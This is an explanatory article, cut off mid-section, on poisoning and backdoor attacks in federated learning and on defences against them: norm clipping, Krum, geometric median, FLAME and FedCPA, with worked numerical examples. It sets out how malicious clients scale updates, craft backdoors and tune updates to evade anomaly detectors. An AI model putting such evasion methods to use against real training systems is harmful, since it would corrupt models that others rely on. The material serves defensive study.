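# Parameter-level defences against poisoning in federated learning

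## Federated learning and poisoned updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many parties who hold it. A central server keeps the shared, or global, model. The participants, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the result. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the text people type is ideal for training a next-word predictor but includes private information such as passwords. According to *SoK*, a benchmark study of attacks and defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), Google now uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses it to personalise Siri.

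The server has no access to the clients' data or training, so a client can send back arbitrary updates. In a poisoning attack, malicious clients exploit this to damage the global model or plant a backdoor in it. Most defences run on the server and try to detect malicious updates before they enter the model. Norm and distance filters assess each update as a whole, by its length or its distance from the others. Parameter-level defences compare clients on selected parameters within their updates.

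### One round of federated averaging

We can treat a neural network as a long list of numbers, called its parameters. φᵗ denotes the global model's parameters at round t. The standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), works as follows.

1. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends them φᵗ.
2. Client i, which holds nᵢ training examples, makes one or more passes over them by stochastic gradient descent and ends with its own parameters θᵢ.
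3. The client returns its update, the vector of differences Δᵢ = θᵢ − φᵗ. Each entry of this vector is a coordinate: the change to one parameter.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and adds the average to the global model:

φᵗ⁺¹ = φᵗ + Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) Δᵢ, where n = Σᵢ nᵢ.

In the original version, the clients return θᵢ and the server averages those, which gives the same result because the weights sum to one. Papers on poisoning often drop the weights. Han, Park and colleagues (2023) do so in *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* because an attacker could increase its influence by enlarging its dataset.

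Take a model with four parameters and three clients, A, B and C, with equally many examples, so that each weight is one third.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global model before the round | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Update from A | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Update from B | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Update from C | 0.36 | −0.12 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
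| Average update | 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Global model after the round | 0.80 | −0.32 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

The clients' updates all raise the first parameter and lower the second, but barely change the other two. The next two examples show what C might send if it were malicious.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C reverses its honest update and triples it | −1.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
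| Average with A and B | −0.18 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| C keeps its honest update but changes one entry | 0.36 | −0.12 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| Average with A and B | 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

In the first case, the model moves in the wrong direction on both parameters that mattered, even though two of the three clients were honest. In the second, the first three parameters are exactly right, but the fourth changes by 0.51 when honest training would have left it unchanged.

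Nothing limits C to these choices. If C knows the other two updates, it can make the average equal any vector v it wants by sending 3v − Δ_A − Δ_B. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) contains the general proof: no rule that combines the updates linearly, as averaging does, withstands even one participant that sends arbitrary vectors. (The literature calls such a participant "Byzantine".)

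A real attacker does not usually know the other clients' updates, but does not need to. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) observed that the honest updates roughly cancel out as the global model converges. An attacker can therefore replace the global model with a chosen model X by training X locally and sending the difference X − φᵗ, multiplied by the factor by which averaging will shrink it. That factor was 100 in their experiments. With this method, which they named model replacement, a single update from one client raised accuracy on the attacker's hidden task to almost 100% in one round and left ordinary accuracy unaffected. The hidden function then faded gradually as honest clients continued training. Training on doctored data without scaling the update failed to implant the hidden function in a single round.

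### What the attacker wants and what it controls

C's two attacks illustrate the two goals that the literature distinguishes. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, for example by reversing the update, sending random noise or training on shuffled labels. A targeted attack, or backdoor, makes the model give an output the attacker chose on inputs that contain a trigger, while it behaves normally on everything else. Han and colleagues used a patch of 5 × 5 pixels in the corner of an image as their trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues mostly used features of the scene itself. For example, their backdoored classifier labelled cars with racing stripes as birds. This kind of trigger is worse for a defender because nobody has to alter the image. The term "targeted" sometimes has a broader meaning. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues,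 2026) applies it to any attack that degrades one specific task and spares the rest.

Attacks also differ in where the attacker intervenes. Data poisoning alters the training examples but leaves the training procedure unchanged, while model poisoning alters the procedure or the resulting update. The usual threat model permits both, since an attacker who has taken over a phone controls everything on it. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' version, the attacker controls the compromised client's data, learning rate, number of training passes and submitted update, and may change tactics from round to round. The attacker does not control the server's aggregation rule or the training of honest clients.

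There is less agreement on what the attacker knows. Han and colleagues assume that it cannot see honest clients' updates. Several attacks in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues do use them, for instance to compute the mean and spread of each coordinate and stay just inside. An attacker may also know the defence, in which case the attack is adaptive. Bagdasaryan and colleagues built one by adding a second term to the attacker's training loss:

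L = α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano.

Here L_class measures error on the ordinary and hidden tasks together, L_ano is the server's anomaly score for the model, and α sets the trade-off between the two. The attacker thus trains the model to carry the backdoor while looking normal by the server's test. The method works against any detector whose score the attacker can compute and minimise.

Almost all work in the field assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half the clients. With f malicious clients out of n, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives f < n/2 as the best tolerance any aggregation rule can reach. A server with no data of its own can only compare clients with one another, so once most clients are malicious, the honest ones look like outliers. Some rules have a slightly stricter limit, such as Krum, an early distance filter, which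 requires 2f + 2 < n.

Within that limit, the malicious share varies widely between papers. Han and colleagues make 20% of clients malicious by default. Zhang and colleagues varied the share from 10% to 48% and found that reversed updates did more damage as it grew, with the global model losing a further 35% of accuracy at 48%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered shares of 1% or less. How realistic 20% is depends on the setting. Among five hospitals it means one compromised hospital, whereas for a keyboard with a million users it means 200,000 compromised phones.

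### Measuring the damage

Experiments report main-task accuracy and attack success rate. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the global model gets right. Attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. Main-task accuracy is enough for evaluating untargeted attacks. Evaluating backdoors requires both measures, since a server could lower the attack success rate by rejecting every update, but the resulting model would be useless.

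Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the backdoors in two studies of plain averaging. Han and colleagues ran FedAvg with no defence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, with a fifth of the clients malicious. When the malicious clients sent random noise, accuracy ended at 32.7%, which any operator would notice. When they planted a backdoor, accuracy ended at 72.1% and the attack success rate at 71.0%. The pattern was similar when Zhang and colleagues tested plain averaging on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Across seven targeted attacks and several training set-ups, accuracy averaged 89.6% and the attack success rate averaged 76.7%.

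Attack success rates depend on the test data and on when they are measured. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried an older attack that failed completely, its success rate was still 10%, because a tenth of the test images really were birds, the class the attacker had chosen. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for at least one round, while Han and colleagues average over the last ten rounds of training. A backdoor that appears and then fades would count as a success under the first rule but could barely raise the average under the second.

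### Clients whose data differ

So far the honest clients in the example have sent similar updates. In practice honest updates often differ, which is the main difficulty for any defence that looks for outliers. If the training examples were dealt out to clients at random, each client's data would be a fair sample of the whole, and the data would be IID (independent and identically distributed). Real clients have non-IID data. One person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts, so their honest updates point in different directions.

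Researchers have to simulate uneven data across clients because the standard datasets aren't divided among clients. McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST digits by label, cut them into 200 blocks and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so that most clients saw only two digits. They called this split pathological. The usual method today uses the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew one such list for each client (for example, 60% cats, 25% trucks and smaller shares of other classes) and then assigned images to match. Clients differ more at lower values of the concentration parameter, written α in some papers and β in others. As the parameter approaches zero, each client holds a single class, and as it grows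 without limit, all clients get the same mix.

Skewed client data can greatly reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. In the most skewed settings Hsu and colleagues tested, plain FedAvg reached only 30.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.0% for the same kind of model trained on all the data in one place. They also noted that longer local training makes clients' updates vary more.

Papers on poisoning commonly set the parameter to 0.5, as Han and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both do; Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 0.9. These numbers are less comparable than they look. Hsu and colleagues spread α over the classes, so with ten classes and α = 0.5 each class gets a concentration of 0.05. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), on federated fine-tuning, uses a definition in which each class gets the full 0.5. For K classes with concentration a each,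 the variance of one class's share is

(1/K)(1 − 1/K) / (Ka + 1).

With K = 10 and α = 0.5, the standard deviation of a class's share around its mean of 10% is about 24 percentage points under the first definition and about 12 under the second. The maximum is 30, when each client has only one class. The same α can therefore mean moderately different clients or very different ones, depending on which definition the experimenter used.

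An honest client with unusual data looks like an attacker, which makes defence difficult. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the server should by design accept models that differ considerably from the global one, since unusual data are the reason for training across many clients. Their attack uses the wide spread of honest updates to avoid detection. Han and colleagues also observe that when honest updates are spread widely enough, malicious ones no longer stand out by distance.

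### What the server is allowed to see

Inspecting updates as described so far requires the server to read each one individually. In a system designed to protect privacy, the server may not be able to do this, because an update can reveal the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a language model with at least one parameter per vocabulary word that changes only if the user typed that word. Anyone who can see which coordinates of such an update are non-zero can tell which words the user typed.

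Their remedy, secure aggregation, gives the server the sum of the updates and nothing else. In its simplest form each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Take the fourth coordinate of the example, where A sends 0.00, B sends 0.03 and the malicious C sends 1.50. Suppose the shared numbers are 5 for A and B, −2 for A and C, and 7 for B and C. The server receives

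- from A: 0.00 + 5 − 2 = 3.00
- from B: 0.03 − 5 + 7 = 2.03
- from C: 1.50 + 2 − 7 = −3.50

The total is 1.53, the same as without the masks, and the individual values are meaningless on their own. The real protocol uses whole numbers in modular arithmetic and has further steps to handle clients that drop out halfway. Masking doesn't affect FedAvg, which needs only sums, as Google's engineers pointed out in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019). *DisAgg* (2026) still treats protecting individual contributions in this way as a central design requirement for practical systems.

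A defence that compares clients cannot work when the server sees only the sum of their updates. The server can no longer find C's 1.50, the one suspicious number in the round, or trace it to C. *BaFFLe* (2020) states that keeping poisoned updates out requires inspecting individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation. Its own method looks for signs of a backdoor in the global model instead. As a compromise, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SAFELearning*, sort clients into random subgroups and let the server see each subgroup's sum, which is enough to flag a suspicious group while hiding its members' individual updates. But a defence that ranks or compares the coordinates of each client's update needs that update in the clear, so whoever deploys one must give up the privacy that secure aggregation provides or find another way to provide it.

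Even if the server can read the individual updates, it must decide what to check. An entry of 1.50 among values below 0.4 is easy to catch, so suppose C instead sends 0.20 in the fourth coordinate and its honest values elsewhere. The length of its update, the square root of the sum of squares, rises from 0.38 to 0.43, which is well within what unusual data might produce. In the fourth coordinate alone, however, C sends 0.20, while A and B send 0.00 and 0.03. If A and B keep sending the same values, seven such rounds move that parameter as far as the single update with the 1.50 entry did.

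A server can judge an update as a whole or by selected coordinates. It could inspect every coordinate if there were only four, but an update to the image classifier that Han and colleagues trained has about 11 million, and honest clients with different data will disagree on many of them by chance. A single length or distance combines all this variation, which obscures a small, concentrated change. Checking selected coordinates could reveal the change, but only if the server has a rule that selects the right ones, and an adaptive attacker may know the rule.

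## What norm and distance filters measure

The best-known norm and distance filters differ in what they measure (an update's length, its distance from other updates, or its angle to them) and in how they treat an unusual update.

### Length: norm bounding

The norm of an update Δ, written ‖Δ‖, is its length. In norm bounding the server sets a threshold M and ignores any update that is longer. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, assume that the attacker knows M and always stays within it. Against such an attacker the server gains nothing by rejecting long updates, so they shrink ("clip") them instead. The server replaces each Δᵢ with

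Δᵢ / max(1, ‖Δᵢ‖ / M).

An update shorter than M stays as it is. A longer one keeps its direction and ends up with length M.

The honest updates of A, B and C in the four-parameter example have norms between 0.28 and 0.38, so clipping at M = 0.5 would not change them. When C puts 1.50 in the fourth coordinate, its update has a norm of 1.55, so the server multiplies the whole update by 0.32, which reduces the 1.50 to 0.48. C's less conspicuous update, with 0.20 in that coordinate, has a norm below M, so the server does not change it.

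### Distance: Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proposed Krum in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. With n clients, of which at most f are malicious, the server gives each client i the score

s(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Δᵢ. The client with the lowest score wins, and its update alone changes the global model. The restriction to close neighbours prevents a form of collusion. If the score counted all the other updates, some malicious clients could send extreme vectors that drag the average of all updates far away, and another could then send that average and win.

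Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so there must be at least five clients in total if one is malicious. The table adds two honest clients, D and E, and uses C's less conspicuous update. Each client's score covers its two nearest neighbours.

| Client | Update | Norm | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.30, −0.10, 0.02, 0.00) | 0.32 | 0.003 |
| B | (0.24, −0.14, 0.01, 0.03) | 0.28 | 0.009 |
| C (malicious) | (0.36, −0.12, 0.00, 0.20) | 0.43 | 0.083 |
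| D | (0.28, −0.11, 0.01, 0.02) | 0.30 | 0.004 |
| E | (0.33, −0.13, 0.02, −0.01) | 0.36 | 0.006 |

Krum picks A. C's norm is only a fifth above E's, but its score is nine times that of B, whose score is the highest among the honest clients. So with four coordinates, a distance filter detects a change that a norm filter misses.

Krum keeps only one update, so it discards the other honest clients' work. Multi-Krum, which the original paper calls m-Krum, runs Krum repeatedly, removing the selected update each time, until it has m updates, and then averages them. The proof requires n − m > 2f + 2, so with 20 clients, four of them malicious, the server can average at most nine updates.

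The geometric median doesn't choose among the updates. It is the point z with the smallest weighted sum of distances to all of them:

z = argmin Σᵢ αᵢ ‖z − Δᵢ‖,

where αᵢ is client i's weight, for example its share of the training examples. The distances are not squared. If they were, the minimiser would be the ordinary average, which a single remote point can drag anywhere. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, compute it by repeated averaging. In each pass, client i gets the weight αᵢ divided by its distance from the current z, and the weighted average becomes the next z. Three passes were enough in their experiments. Each client gets one weight for its entire model, so a client far from the centre loses influence on every coordinate equally.

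This method partly avoids the conflict with secure aggregation, because each pass needs only sums. The server broadcasts z, and each device calculates its own weight. The method requires three times the communication and assumes a weaker threat model, in which a malicious device may send a corrupted model but must calculate its weight honestly. Pillutla and colleagues therefore exclude fully malicious devices.

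### Angle: FLAME

*FLAME* (2021) combines three steps against backdoors. The first uses the cosine distance between two clients' parameter vectors θᵢ and θⱼ:

cᵢⱼ = 1 − (θᵢ · θⱼ) / (‖θᵢ‖ ‖θⱼ‖).

Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The HDBSCAN algorithm groups clients that are close by this measure. The server requires a cluster of at least n/2 + 1 of the n clients and discards the rest. Earlier defences split the clients into two groups and dropped the smaller one. That removes honest clients when nobody is attacking, and it can fail when an attacker plants several backdoors at once, since some of the poisoned models may be grouped with the honest ones.

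In the second step, the server clips the remaining updates to the median norm of all the updates it received. The median falls as honest updates get shorter during training, and an attacker with fewer than half the clients can't push it beyond the range of honest norms. Finally, the server averages the clipped models with equal weights and adds random noise in proportion to the clipping threshold. The noise is meant to counter backdoored models that differ little from honest ones in angle or length, since according to *FLAME*, clustering can't reliably find them.

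*FLAME* justifies the cosine distance by noting that an attacker can't change an update's angle by scaling it up. That is true of updates, but the published algorithm compares whole models, which all contain the same global model. In the example, the cosine distance between updates is 0.027 from A to B and 0.117 from A to the malicious C, about four times as much. Between whole models, the distances are 0.0022 and 0.0033, only about 1.5 times as much, because the parameters that the clients received from the server dominate both vectors.

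### Median and trimmed mean

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines two other standard rules, which work on one coordinate at a time. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values for each coordinate. The trimmed mean removes the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β of those values and averages the rest.

In the fourth coordinate, the five clients send −0.01, 0.00, 0.02, 0.03 and C's 0.20. The plain average is 0.048, while the four honest clients average 0.01. The median is 0.02, and the trimmed mean with β = 0.2, which drops −0.01 and 0.20, is 0.017. Neither the median nor the trimmed mean would change if C sent 1.50 or a million.

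These rules act on coordinates, but they are not parameter-level defences in the sense used here, because they apply the same operation to every coordinate and select none as informative. They also do not assess each client as a whole. They drop C's extreme value from the fourth coordinate but count its other values as usual. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls them dimension-wise filters and Krum a vector-wise filter. It classes norm bounding as a modification of updates rather than a filter.

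*Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning* (2020) derives the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median from the same optimisation problem, using the Euclidean norm for the first and the sum of absolute values for the second. With the sum of absolute values, the problem splits into a separate one for each coordinate, so a client's value in one coordinate doesn't affect its influence in another.

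Treating each coordinate separately has an advantage when the corrupted coordinates are scattered across different updates. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) defines a coordinate-by-coordinate standard of resilience and proves that no rule that outputs one of the submitted vectors can meet it. Krum selects one of the submitted updates, so it accepts all of that update's coordinates, including any corrupted ones.

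The drawback is that small errors accumulate across coordinates. If a fifth of the clients send high values in every coordinate, the median settles at the 62.5th percentile of the honest values, about a third of a standard deviation above their centre. This shift is negligible in one coordinate, but the total error grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that this growth is unavoidable for the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean if the only assumption about honest updates is that their covariance is bounded. More complex estimators avoid it. Yin and colleagues obtain better rates by also assuming that honest values are not too skewed.

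### A small change among a million coordinates

Distance exposed C easily in the five-client example, but real updates have far more than four coordinates. Suppose an idealised update has 1,000,000 coordinates, and honest changes to them are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. Its norm is about √1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10. An attacker starts from such an update and adds 0.05 to 1,000 of its coordinates, an addition with norm √1,000 × 0.05 ≈ 1.58. Because the addition is unrelated to the rest of the update, the squared norms add, and the new norm is about √(10² + 1.58²) ≈ 10.12.

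| | Honest update | With the addition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the whole update | 10.00 | 10.12 | +1.2% |
| Distance to an honest update | 14.14 | 14.23 | +0.6% |
| Norm on the 1,000 coordinates | 0.32 | 1.61 | five times as large |

The distance changes by a smaller percentage than the norm because it includes the random variation of two updates. The geometric median, which weights clients by inverse distance, would give the attacker roughly 1.2% less weight than an honest client. Cosine distance doesn't distinguish the attacker either. Independent vectors of this size are almost exactly at right angles, so the cosine distance between two updates is within 0.001 of 1, whether both are honest or one is the attacker's.

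The coordinate-wise median does somewhat better. If a fifth of the clients make this addition, plain averaging moves each of the 1,000 coordinates by 0.01. The median moves them by about 0.003, so about a third of the attack still gets through in every round.

A server that checked only the 1,000 altered coordinates would easily detect the attack. It has no list of those coordinates, but in this example it can detect the attack by counting large entries. An honest update has about 63 entries larger than 0.04 in absolute value, while the attacker's has about 900.

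The independence assumption makes the whole-update norm look like a much better detector than it is in practice. When a million independent terms are summed, their random variations nearly cancel, so honest norms vary by only about 0.07%. A rise of 1.2% would then be about 17 standard deviations, which any server could detect. But real clients differ in how much data they hold, what it contains and how far they train, and these differences lengthen or shorten the whole update. Even in the small example, the honest norms range from 0.28 to 0.36. If honest norms vary by just 5%, a rise of 1.2% is too small to stand out.

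The assumption also makes the coordinate-level comparison look better than it should. In a real network, parameters that serve the same purpose change together. An honest client whose photographs are mostly of one rare class may shift all the weights that feed into that class, and its norm on those coordinates could also be several times the usual one. The fivefold contrast therefore shows how much a whole-update measure can dilute the signal, but a real defence may find a smaller one. Whether selecting coordinates helps depends on how honest clients vary on the selected coordinates.

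### Uneven data and attackers who must move far

Non-IID data weaken distance filters because they compare each update with the spread of the honest ones. If B has unusual data and honestly sends (0.05, −0.30, 0.15, 0.10), its Krum score rises to 0.24, while C's stays at 0.083. Krum would still choose A, but a server that dropped the client with the worst score would drop B and keep the attacker.

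The theory of Krum contains the same dependence. The proof in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, which already excludes clients with different data. It also requires

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖,

where g is the average honest update, d the number of coordinates, σ the standard deviation per coordinate, and η a factor that grows with the number of clients. The product √d · σ is the typical distance of an honest update from g. With 20 clients and four malicious ones, η is about 9.6, so the average honest update must be more than nine times as long as that distance. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) gives a condition of the same form for the geometric median, with a different constant. As training converges, g shrinks towards zero while the variation between clients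 remains, and the condition eventually fails.

Later analyses do not require honest clients to share one distribution, but the permitted error still grows with the spread of their updates. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), which studies clients with different data, bounds the squared distance between the output of a slightly modified Krum and the honest average. The bound is 6(1 + f / (n − 2f)) times the honest updates' mean squared distance from their average. That factor is 8 with four malicious clients out of 20 and 18 with eight. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) bounds the distances from Krum's chosen update to its neighbours by twice the honest spread, measured in summed squares. For the geometric median, the classical result that Pillutla and colleagues use depends on the honest model farthest from the centre, so one unusual honest client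 can loosen the guarantee. With a fifth of the weight malicious, the error can be up to 2.7 times that model's distance from the centre.

Yet filters do stop attacks that require large updates, most clearly model replacement, which relies on scaling them up. In the million-coordinate example, suppose a lone attacker among 100 clients wants to shift the averaged model by 0.05 on 1,000 coordinates in one round. The attacker has to send a change of 5.0 on each of those coordinates, which gives the update a norm of about 158, compared with 10 for an honest one. Clipping the norm to 10 reduces the shift in the average from 0.05 to about 0.003 per coordinate.

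Sun and colleagues tested a threshold M on update norms using EMNIST digits handwritten by 3,383 people. Each writer had a distinct style, so the data were non-IID without an artificial split. Each round involved 30 clients, one of them malicious, and the attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' 7s as 1s. The attacker knew M and trained its model to stay within M/30 of the global model, so that its update would just meet the limit after being multiplied by 30. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had norms below 2. A threshold of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. A threshold of 5 did not stop it, though adding a little random noise at that threshold helped.

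The test conditions favoured the defence because honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s from the same writers, which worked against the backdoor. Sun and colleagues also warned that an attacker who plans over several rounds might find a better strategy under the same limit.

Pillutla and colleagues found a similar contrast between large and small deviations. When malicious devices chose their models to reverse the average, FedAvg diverged in almost every setting, while the geometric median still converged. When the devices only trained on corrupted data (negative images or reversed text), the geometric median helped a linear model but made little difference to neural networks.

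### Deviation as the deciding quantity

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generalises this pattern by describing a backdoor attack in terms of its deviation δ, the distance between the expected average of the malicious updates and that of the honest ones. Norm bounding, robust averaging and outlier detection work better as δ grows, because a distant update is easier to detect or loses more of its influence when the defence limits it. Defences that try to remove a backdoor afterwards, for instance by fine-tuning the global model on a little clean data, work better when δ is small, because removing a strongly embedded backdoor requires so much retraining that the model's ordinary accuracy suffers.

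Some researchers argue that each filter has one deviation threshold above which it removes the backdoor and another below which it accepts the update. The existence of the lower threshold is hard to dispute, since a filter that accepts honest updates must also accept some updates close to them. But an accepted update may be too weak to implant a backdoor, and only experiments can show whether it is.

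Fenaux and colleagues tested this with an attacker much stronger than a realistic one. The attacker knows the defence and its settings, and sees all the honest updates before sending its own. Against Krum, it uses binary search along the line from the average honest update to the malicious update it wants to send, to find the farthest point that Krum still selects. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and recorded the smallest number of malicious clients that broke each defence.

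| Defence | Malicious clients needed, IID data | Attack success rate at that number | Malicious clients needed, non-IID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 1 |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 90.5% | not reported |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | not reported |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 4 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 2 |

Median of means averages client updates within random groups, then takes the coordinate-wise median of the group averages. Multi-Metrics scores each client by combining two distance measures with cosine similarity. Main-task accuracy stayed between 76% and 88% in the IID tests, so the model still worked on its main task despite the attacks.

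The million-coordinate example explains Krum's failure against a single malicious client. Two honest updates are about 14.1 apart because each contains its own random variation. An attacker who knows the honest average can send that average, which is only about 10 from every honest update because it lacks this variation. The attacker can then add a deviation of almost 10 in any direction and still score better than the honest clients. Spread over 1,000 coordinates, that deviation is more than 0.3 on each, or 30 honest standard deviations, yet the update's length remains roughly normal. Several malicious clients can do even better by sending identical vectors, since the distances between them are zero.

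With non-IID data, the attacker needed fewer malicious clients to break Multi-Metrics than with IID data, but more to break FLAME (four instead of two). The FLAME result may be partly due to the choice of threshold. Fenaux and colleagues set the limit at an attack success rate of 50%, and two clients had only just exceeded it on IID data.

The proposed remedy is to follow a filter with fine-tuning on clean data. With fine-tuning, Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics withstood eight malicious clients out of 20 on both kinds of data, but norm bounding still failed with four malicious clients and median of means with two. The remedy also requires the server to hold its own clean examples, 2,000 in the main tests, and FLAME's main-task accuracy fell from about 80% to 75% with eight malicious clients.

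δ is a single distance, so it does not measure how a change is spread across coordinates. This is its main limitation for choosing between whole updates and selected coordinates. Adding 0.05 to 1,000 coordinates or 0.0016 to all million gives a deviation of about 1.6. A norm or distance filter treats the two alike, although each altered coordinate moves by five standard deviations of the honest updates in the first case and less than a sixth of one in the second. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2023) found in *FedPerturb* that distances in high-dimensional spaces fail to identify changes to a small subset of parameters. Their untargeted attack, which perturbs only such a subset, got past three defences with 2% of clients malicious.

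## Comparing the most and least important parameters: FedCPA

Distances can miss a change to a small subset of parameters, so Han and colleagues compare clients by which parameters matter most and least. Their defence, FedCPA (Federated learning with Critical Parameter Analysis), ranks the parameters of each client's model by importance and checks whether the same ones come first and last across clients. If two honest clients send very different updates but their rankings match in this way, the server can still recognise both as honest.

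### Which parameters change rank

The idea comes from an experiment on how training changes the importance ranking of parameters. Han and colleagues ranked the roughly 11 million parameters of a ResNet18 image classifier by importance in the global model. Clients then trained the model for one round on their own shares of CIFAR-10, and the researchers ranked the parameters again in each client's model. With honest clients, the most important parameters largely kept their ranks, and the least important also moved less than those in the middle.

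The FedCPA paper compared two copies of the same global model, one trained normally and one with a malicious objective, by measuring the difference in their parameters' rank changes. Poisoning increased rank changes most at the top and bottom of the ranking. This held for both a backdoor attack and label flipping, an untargeted attack in which malicious clients train on randomly changed labels. It also held at several levels of data skew and on three image datasets.

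They explain the honest pattern by the roles that parameters play. The most important parameters shape the model's predictions, so honest training mostly preserves their order, while the least important have so little effect that training neglects them. A poisoner has to alter the important parameters to disrupt the model. Poisoning also puts unused parameters to work, which makes the model overfit to the malicious data. This last idea resembles a finding from research on mislabelled data. According to *Robust early-learning*, only some of a network's parameters matter for fitting correct labels, and the rest tend to fit wrong ones. (That paper calls only the first kind critical, whereas FedCPA's critical parameters come from both ends of the ranking.)

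The experiments show how ranks change but not why, and some of the pattern could come from the arithmetic of ranks. Many parameters in the middle of the list probably have nearly equal scores, so a tiny change in score there would move a parameter past thousands of others. And if poisoned training reshuffled the list completely at random, a parameter at either end would move by half the list's length on average, but one in the middle by only a quarter. An attack that scrambled the order thoroughly enough would therefore cause larger rank changes at the ends than in the middle, whether or not it used idle parameters.

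A direct test of the explanation would reset the least important parameters of a poisoned model to their old values and check whether the backdoor survived. Han and colleagues don't report such a test. FedCPA can work without the explanation as long as the pattern holds, but the explanation would help predict whether a new kind of attack will produce the same pattern.

### The importance score

FedCPA scores parameter n in client i's model by multiplying its change by its value after training and dropping the sign:

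pᵢ[n] = |Δᵢ[n] · θᵢ[n]|.

The size of the change reflects how strongly training affected the parameter, and the size of the weight reflects how much the parameter contributes to the model's predictions. A large weight that did not change during training scores zero.

Research on pruning, which removes unneeded connections from a network, gives a reason for multiplying the two. In *SNIP*, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) gave each connection a switch, set to 1 if the connection is present and 0 if it is absent. They calculated how fast the training loss changes as the switch begins to move away from 1. By the chain rule, this rate is the weight times the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, so after one small step FedCPA's score is almost proportional to this sensitivity. After a full pass over a client's data, the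 two are less closely proportional. When Lee and colleagues removed the least sensitive connections before training, the networks reached virtually the same accuracy, which suggests that ordinary training can do without many of a network's parameters.

In the five-client example, the malicious C puts 0.20 in the fourth coordinate and honest values elsewhere. The importance scores are as follows.

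| Client | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 | Top two | Bottom two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.240 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.000 | {1, 2} | {3, 4} |
| B | 0.178 | 0.048 | 0.001 | 0.025 | {1, 2} | {3, 4} |
| C (malicious) | 0.310 | 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.200 | {1, 4} | {2, 3} |
| D | 0.218 | 0.034 | 0.001 | 0.016 | {1, 2} | {3, 4} |
| E | 0.274 | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.008 | {1, 2} | {3, 4} |

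All four honest clients have the same top and bottom sets, even though their updates differ. In C's model, the fourth parameter now ranks second in importance, which moves the second parameter into the bottom set.

FedCPA uses only the order of the scores and has no separate check on an update's length or direction, which filters do check. If the changes are small relative to the weights, doubling every change roughly doubles every score, and the ranking stays the same. Reversing an update also has little effect. A weight of 0.500 that rises by 0.001 scores 0.000501, and one that falls by 0.001 scores 0.000499. An attacker who reversed or moderately enlarged an honest update could therefore keep an almost normal ranking.

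### Comparing two models

By default, k is 1% of the parameters, so for ResNet18 the server takes the 110,000 highest-scoring and the 110,000 lowest-scoring parameters from each client. It compares two clients' top sets by their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared members divided by the number of members in either set:

J(S, S′) = |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|.

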